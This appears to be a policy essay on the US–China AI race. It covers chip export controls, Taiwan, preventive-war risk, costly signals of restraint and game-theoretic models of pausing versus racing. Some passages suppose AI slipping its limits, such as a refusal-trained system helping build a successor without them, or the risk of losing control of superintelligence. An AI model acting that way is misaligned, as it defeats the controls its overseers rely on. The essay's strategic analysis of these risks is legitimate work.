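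Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a total score of 12 million on the government's measure of processing performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, and data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

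The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule calls the products "super intelligence" chips (BIS 2026). The phrase may be little more than a slogan, but a Chinese official who took it literally could conclude that the United States wanted superintelligence for itself.

Congress may go further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require tracking of exported advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron.

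### How far the controls slow China

Some chips still get past the export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In China, Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence but still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips last quarter.

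Smuggling and remote access weaken the controls, but they are also signs that the controls hurt Chinese companies. These companies would have little reason to go to this trouble if they could easily buy equally good chips at home.

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, but this gap is hard to interpret. If better methods halved the computing power needed for any given result every year, a developer with a quarter of its rival's computing power would reach each result two years later. The much smaller actual gap could mean that China's shortage is less severe than in this example, or that Chinese developers make up for it by copying American models. It does not show how advanced Chinese models would be without the controls.

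### Taiwan's factories and the timing of an attack

Copeland wrote in *When Trade Leads to War* (2022) that China depended on Taiwan for more than 90 per cent of its high-tech chips, and that only Taiwan could mass-produce the most advanced kinds at high quality. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still described Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chips as large. Defense Priorities, a Washington research group, quotes the entrepreneur Steve Blank, who compared controlling advanced chip production in this century to controlling oil in the last.

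Many people think these factories protect Taiwan as a "silicon shield", because China and the United States would both lose too much if a war stopped production. On this view, China will hold back while it needs chips from Taiwan. American controls weaken the shield, because China risks less by attacking if it has already lost access to the best chips. In the table, China's restraint falls from 20 to 2.5 as a cut-off becomes likely.

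A second argument is that self-sufficiency in chips will remove the restraint on war over Taiwan. If China learns to make advanced chips, a war will harm it less. If the United States builds enough factories at home, it may have less reason to defend the island. If this argument is right, the danger will grow over several years, but China also has a reason to wait until its own factories are ready.

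If China were tempted to seize Taiwan's chip factories, becoming self-sufficient in chips would make war less likely, since China would no longer need them. But seizing the factories would probably not secure a supply of chips. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the most advanced factories cannot operate without machines that only ASML makes, and Copeland adds that an attack might destroy the factories by accident. The War on the Rocks article argues that trade still deters conflict, but not through the mechanism that the idea of a silicon shield assumes.

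A third argument is that a Chinese leader who expected to lose the AI race might attack Taiwan sooner. Even if China could not use the island's chip factories, closing them would hurt American developers, who also rely on them.

A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories could narrow the American lead over China in AI computing power. In an invented example, the United States has 200 units of computing power and adds 100 a year, 90 of them from Taiwan. China has 40 units and adds 20 a year, 5 of them from Taiwan. After two years of peace, the United States has 400 units to China's 80, or five times as much. If a war closes the factories at the start, the United States has 220 units to China's 70 after two years, or about three times as much. It keeps a lead because a war over Taiwan would leave the chips in American data centres untouched.

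Attacking Taiwan would do little to stop an intelligence explosion that was only months away. An attack would matter more in a long race in which each side needed many new chips, but a long race would also give China more time to build its own.

Rendall and colleagues describe a less direct danger. They think an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. That could happen even if neither government planned to attack because of AI.

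### What China has done about Taiwan

After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles and held large exercises. Its economic sanctions fell mainly on Taiwanese farm products, and Copeland notes that China carefully avoided restricting Taiwan's chip exports. This is good evidence that China wanted to protect its chip supply, but weaker evidence that chips prevented an invasion, since China may have had no plan to invade that year.

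Copeland also reports that in June 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said China should invade Taiwan and take its chip factories if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia. The economist was not announcing government policy. Sanctions on that scale would do far more damage than chip controls, and Copeland thinks they would devastate China's economy.

At the time, Copeland wanted the United States to reassure China that it could keep buying Taiwanese chips, but not the Dutch machines needed to make them. American policy soon became stricter, yet China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since. This counts against any simple claim that chip controls cause war, but it does not refute Copeland's theory. He expects states to try diplomacy first, and the changes in American policy gave China some hope of regaining access.

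So far China has answered American controls with economic pressure. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. It then agreed to suspend them, and in return the United States agreed to suspend for one year a rule that had extended export restrictions to more Chinese companies, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026.

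When senators moved to add the three bills to the defence bill in July 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". Its statement, as reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), was about trade and supply chains. A government is unlikely to reveal plans for an attack in such a statement, so this one is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders discuss in private.

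In December 2025, China practised a blockade of Taiwan's main ports with 18 warships and 14 coast guard vessels. A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip exports without damaging the factories. But China has claimed Taiwan since long before anyone made AI chips there, so AI is not needed to explain the exercise.

China's view of the risks also depends on whether it expects the United States to defend Taiwan. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* argues that treating relations as a series of deals can make American commitments look negotiable. Chinese leaders might see this as a window of opportunity even if they had no interest in AI.

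None of these episodes shows that AI has affected Chinese leaders' decisions about when to act on Taiwan. Stronger evidence would be military preparations that sped up after new chip controls or an American AI breakthrough, or official documents that linked AI to the timing.

### How far the comparison with 1941 holds

Like Japan before Pearl Harbor, China depends on an import that the United States can restrict and that a much weaker territory nearby produces. According to Responsible Statecraft, Copeland warns that an all-out effort to contain China economically could push it towards conflict over Taiwan or the South China Sea.

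During the oil embargo, other officials wanted stricter limits than the president did, and Congress is now trying to restrict chip exports more tightly than Trump has. Its efforts make it harder for any president to promise China a lasting supply.

The largest difference is time pressure. Japan's ships and aircraft burned oil every day, so its stockpile was bound to run out. Chips keep working after a cut-off, so China would fall behind as its rivals bought better ones, but its data centres would not have to stop by a particular date.

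China also has better substitutes than Japan had. It makes its own chips, though they are less advanced, and can use older American ones or copy models that others have trained. Its rare earths give it a way to hit back without fighting, which Japan lacked.

Seizing Taiwan would also gain China less than Japan could hope to gain by seizing oil wells, because captured chip factories would still need machines and servicing from abroad. Nuclear weapons make a war over Taiwan far more dangerous than the one Japan chose, and they protect China from conquest if it falls behind in AI.

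The 1941 case supports keeping trade open less strongly than Copeland's essay suggests. In the roundtable, he agrees with Shea that Japan would have fought someone either way, and argues that it would have used the oil restored by a deal to attack the Soviet Union. On this account, Roosevelt kept the embargo knowing that it would draw Japan south. If so, more trade would have changed whom Japan attacked without preventing war.

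## Ways to make a window less dangerous

Keeping trade open gives a declining state less reason to fight. Governments can also make an attack less likely to succeed, make promises of restraint easier to believe, or reduce the power shift itself. All of these are easier when power shifts slowly. It is less clear whether they would still help if AI changed the balance of power within months.

### Making an attack fail or cost more

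Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, sorts the ways to prevent an attack on an AI programme into protecting, threatening and reassuring.

Protecting a programme means intercepting attacks, hiding or hardening its data centres, and keeping enough spare capacity that no single loss stops the work. A government pays for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for remaining weak points. Protection deters a rival only if attacking takes effort or carries risk, since a rival may try an easy, low-risk cyberattack even if it will probably fail. Mueller's category includes striking the rival's means of attack first, which between the United States and China could start a major war.

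Threatening retaliation can be cheaper, because both countries already maintain large armed forces. The threat is believable against a missile strike, which nobody could carry out anonymously, but much less believable against small or untraceable sabotage. Threatening only the attacker's own AI industry may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its weaker programme to destroy its rival's stronger one.

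Reassurance makes peace look better instead of making an attack look worse. Mueller's examples include joint research, openness about AI projects, and even deliberately leaving those projects vulnerable. He warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals trust actions more than words. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy based mainly on protection. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

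*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr, also centres on resilience. He adds mutual pledges not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, but accepts that a single sharp threshold could change his conclusions.

### Whether protection frightens a rival

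Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, works only if AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage. A government that protects its data centres makes it harder for a rival to stop any bid it makes for dominance, which could make the rival more afraid.

Mueller thinks most protection is fairly harmless in this respect, because a sturdier data centre gives its owner little extra power to attack. Mazarr adds that peace between the nuclear powers in the Cold War rested on protected forces that could retaliate, rather than on constant threats to strike first. This comparison supports protecting nuclear forces more clearly than protecting AI projects, because if Fearon is wrong about nuclear deterrence, a protected AI project might one day let a state disarm its rival.

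Timing matters as well. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival's project will let the rival dominate it. It counts being dominated as a loss of 100 and attacking as a loss of 10. An attack has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project while the data centres are unprotected, and a 5 per cent chance once they are protected. In a year, the government will know whether the project is dangerous and will still have time to act. The table shows the value of each choice compared with never attacking.

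| The rival's data centres | Attack now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Will stay unprotected | 6 | 14 |
| Will have protection within a year | 6 | 0 |
| Already have protection | −9 | 0 |

The government can wait if the data centres will stay unprotected, and has no reason to attack if they are already protected. It attacks at once only in the middle row, because the protection being built is closing its window of opportunity. It is therefore safest to finish the protection before a rival becomes frightened.

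A fast shift also weakens the case for staying vulnerable. If the government could not wait a year for better evidence, it would have to choose between 6 and 0 in the top row, and it would attack on suspicion. Early protection would still work, but hurried protection during a crisis could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

### Making promises believable

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made doing so easy. They call this a strategy of restraint. It responds to the commitment problem, and they identify two obstacles to it.

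A country's incentives change as it gains power. Today's penalties may look trivial to a much richer country, and a country that dominates the world may not care about its reputation. Intentions also change over time. New leaders may be more aggressive, and the same leaders may be tempted once domination is within reach.

A government can try to overcome these obstacles with costly signals, which are actions that make a promise more believable because they require a sacrifice. Patell and Guest compare four kinds.

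| Signal | Example | When the government pays | Whether it could restrain an aggressive state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public pledge | Only if it breaks its promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | Money spent now on reassurance | Immediately, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost | A continuing expense, such as running a foreign base | Later, whatever it does | No |
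| Reducible cost | Assets left with a third party | Immediately, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Yes, on the same condition as tying hands |

Their formal appendix shows why sunk costs fail. Let *V* be what an aggressive state gains from dominating its rival, and *m* the cost of the signal. If the state has already incurred *m*, domination is worth *V* − *m* and restraint −*m*. Since *m* is subtracted from both, the state still prefers to dominate. If it incurs *m* only when it breaks its promise of restraint, domination is worth *V* − *m* and restraint 0, so it keeps the promise when *m* is at least *V*.

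In this model, a pledge usually does not reveal whether a state is aggressive, because aggressive and non-aggressive states would both make it to avoid being attacked. The pledge works by making domination unprofitable even for an aggressive state. But a state so aggressive that it would rather suffer a preventive war than leave its advantage unused might refuse to make the pledge.

The appendix also shows how changing intentions can undo a pledge. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained state becomes aggressive and uses its advantage. If its rival would lose *L* by being dominated and *c* by fighting a preventive war, the rival holds back only when *p* is at most *c*/*L*. With *L* at 100 and *c* at 20, the rival attacks if it thinks *p* is above 20 per cent.

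That calculation assumes the rival is sure that the United States will get a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose instead that it sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that the United States is on track to get it. The expected loss from trusting the pledge is then a quarter as large, and the rival holds back unless *p* is above 80 per cent. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint is more practical than the hardest case suggests. The pledge only has to bring the rival's fear below the point at which it would attack. If the rival expects to catch up, the pledge only has to last until it does.

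### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee goes further than a costly signal because it makes domination very difficult or impossible. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or that always refuse to.

Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. A rival would also have to verify that every system it knows about refuses reliably and that there are no secret systems. Even an AI that passed these checks could make an ordinary scientific discovery that later led to a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits.

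Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining weaker measures at first. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could exercise more control over secret weapons programmes and first strikes, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress before a war covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An AI-run first strike might involve no members of the armed forces and be over sooner than that. New rules about AI-designed weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were close.

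A more speculative idea is to keep American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American developers could still use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. To deter the United States, the chips would have to be worth more to it than domination, which is a very high threshold, and an aggressive United States might take them back by force. But it would have to act against its rival and the host at once, which would be harder than attacking the rival alone.

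Other ideas include weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and systems that lock a country's own data centres if it strikes first. Both need sensors that neither side can fool. The hardware to limit what AI chips can do might take several years to develop, so a government that started after an intelligence explosion began would be too late. Governments can make pledges and diplomatic agreements much faster, but these are also the easiest measures to break.

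### Whether rivals would agree to stop

A government would not have to promise restraint if no country gained a decisive lead. The leading states could share their AI, use hardware limits to keep their capabilities roughly equal, or stop work on superintelligence. Mueller suggests that a multinational project might reassure China even without including it, if American allies seemed likely to moderate American policy.

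In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a halt could work, although many people expect that each state would secretly keep going. They argue that racing makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But such an advantage would also give rivals the most reason to attack, make losing control of the AI most dangerous, and make it easiest for whoever controlled the AI to end democracy at home.

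They conclude that states, like Rousseau's stag hunters, face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *t* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*t* on average and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), so a state should hold back if *t* is above about 11 per cent. Inspections could miss a good deal and still provide that much confidence.

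The result depends on how little a state gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 2, *t* would have to be above one third. If it were worth more than 10, each state would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state might race despite the danger. Their example is a United States that estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not.

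Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave open which of these two games applies. They compare the benefit of racing with the danger it creates for everyone. Suppose racing against a cautious rival raises a state's chance of getting AGI first from 50 to 70 per cent, and coming first is worth 100 more than coming second. Racing then gains the state 20, so mutual caution is stable only if the shared harm from a dangerous AGI is above 20.

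They also study a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. If the shared cost is 10, racing has a net gain of 10 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round and states stick to one strategy, caution can survive if it yields about 0.5 more than racing in each round before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50 per cent, caution has to yield 10 more. Faster progress towards AGI therefore makes cooperation harder, because states have less time to benefit from it or to punish a state that cheats.

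Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the simplest version of his model, the United States and China sabotage each other although both would do better by cooperating. Decisive weapons, first strikes and even repeated play make the outcome worse, but growing shared dangers could still lead the two countries to cooperate.

### When a pause suits each state

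The 2026 model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives more exact conditions for a moratorium. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent risk of losing control of superintelligence, while a state that pauses has no such risk. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses. The model sets the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm of losing control relative to that.

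The table applies the model's formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure what it takes to succeed.

| The leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Result in between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause, depending on trust | Cost above 8.9 |
| 88% | Cost below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the state behind races | Cost above 3.6 |

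A large lead makes it easier for the leader to pause, but the state behind may see the pause as its chance to overtake. A smaller prize for winning makes a pause more attractive to both. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence does too, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins. Doubling this uncertainty lowers the limits in the top row from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

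Two of the seven people who built the model are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. They argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control, which would make a moratorium easier. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new safety institutes. These show growing concern but not how governments would weigh the danger against a military advantage.

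The model also leaves out preventive attack. A pause by both states makes the outcome safer but does not remove the power shift, because one of them still wins. A state with a 12 per cent chance of winning would still expect its rival to end up far stronger. The pause gives the two sides time to agree on what happens next, but if they don't, the state that is behind will eventually face the same window.

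### Checking that a halt is real

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, doubt that arms control can work for AI. Inspectors can easily check compliance with a treaty if military technology looks different from civilian technology and is kept apart from it. International inspectors could visit nuclear power plants without learning much about a country's armed forces. But a bank and an army may use the same AI model, so inspectors might need to see its algorithms, training data and uses, and could learn military and commercial secrets in the process.

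Katzke and Futerman accept this argument for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that satellites can see, and to have few links to the rest of the economy until it succeeds. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips could provide further checks. Katzke and Futerman add that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

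Their case is strongest for finding large data centres and weaker for knowing what happens inside them. American companies that hope to build superintelligence also sell AI to millions of customers, so a data centre may be used for ordinary business, forbidden research or both. A ban on all very large training projects would be easier to verify than a ban on superintelligence alone, but it would also stop a larger amount of useful work.

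Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI distinguishable from civilian AI instead of trying to control AI itself. A cartel of leading states and companies would require military AI to run on separate hardware, carry technical markers or follow special safety rules. Governments have created such differences before. Long-range missiles and space rockets began with similar designs, but by the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union kept their missiles in underground silos, while their space rockets stood on open launch pads.

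The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose could reduce mistakes about what a rival's weapons can do. But they assume that the great powers will reach major AI milestones at about the same time and that others will notice. Their proposal therefore addresses an arms race between near equals, and would do little about a state that suddenly pulled ahead with civilian AI.

### Where the remedies conflict

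Openness can reassure a rival, but it can also help the rival choose targets. Large data centres are already hard to hide, but inspectors could also learn which ones matter most and where their power supplies and security are weak. Keeping chips abroad as a guarantee has the same drawback, because the guarantee works only if someone else can take or destroy them. Mueller adds that sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it better able to attack.

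Measures that help without frightening anyone are especially valuable. Mueller singles out the ability to trace attacks, which makes threats of retaliation more believable and reduces the risk of blaming the wrong country. Spare capacity is also fairly unthreatening, though companies may resist paying for it.

Recommendations about what governments should say about AI also conflict. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. Katzke and Futerman, however, need leaders to believe that superintelligence is extremely dangerous before they will agree to stop. The moratorium model suggests a way to reconcile the two, since fear of losing control makes a pause more attractive and belief in a large prize for the winner makes it less so. A government that wants a halt should therefore talk about the danger everyone shares and avoid promising its citizens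 victory.

Slowing only one state can replace one dangerous window with another. If the United States had a six-month lead and paused for a year while China kept going at the same speed, the United States would end up six months behind. American leaders would foresee this while still ahead, and might be tempted to act before their lead disappeared. Stopping both states immediately would avoid that problem but leave China behind, so Chinese leaders would probably want something in return, such as access to American models or chips.

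Such a bargain would be safer if the two sides carried it out in small steps and kept some chips under joint control, so that neither could quickly restart work.
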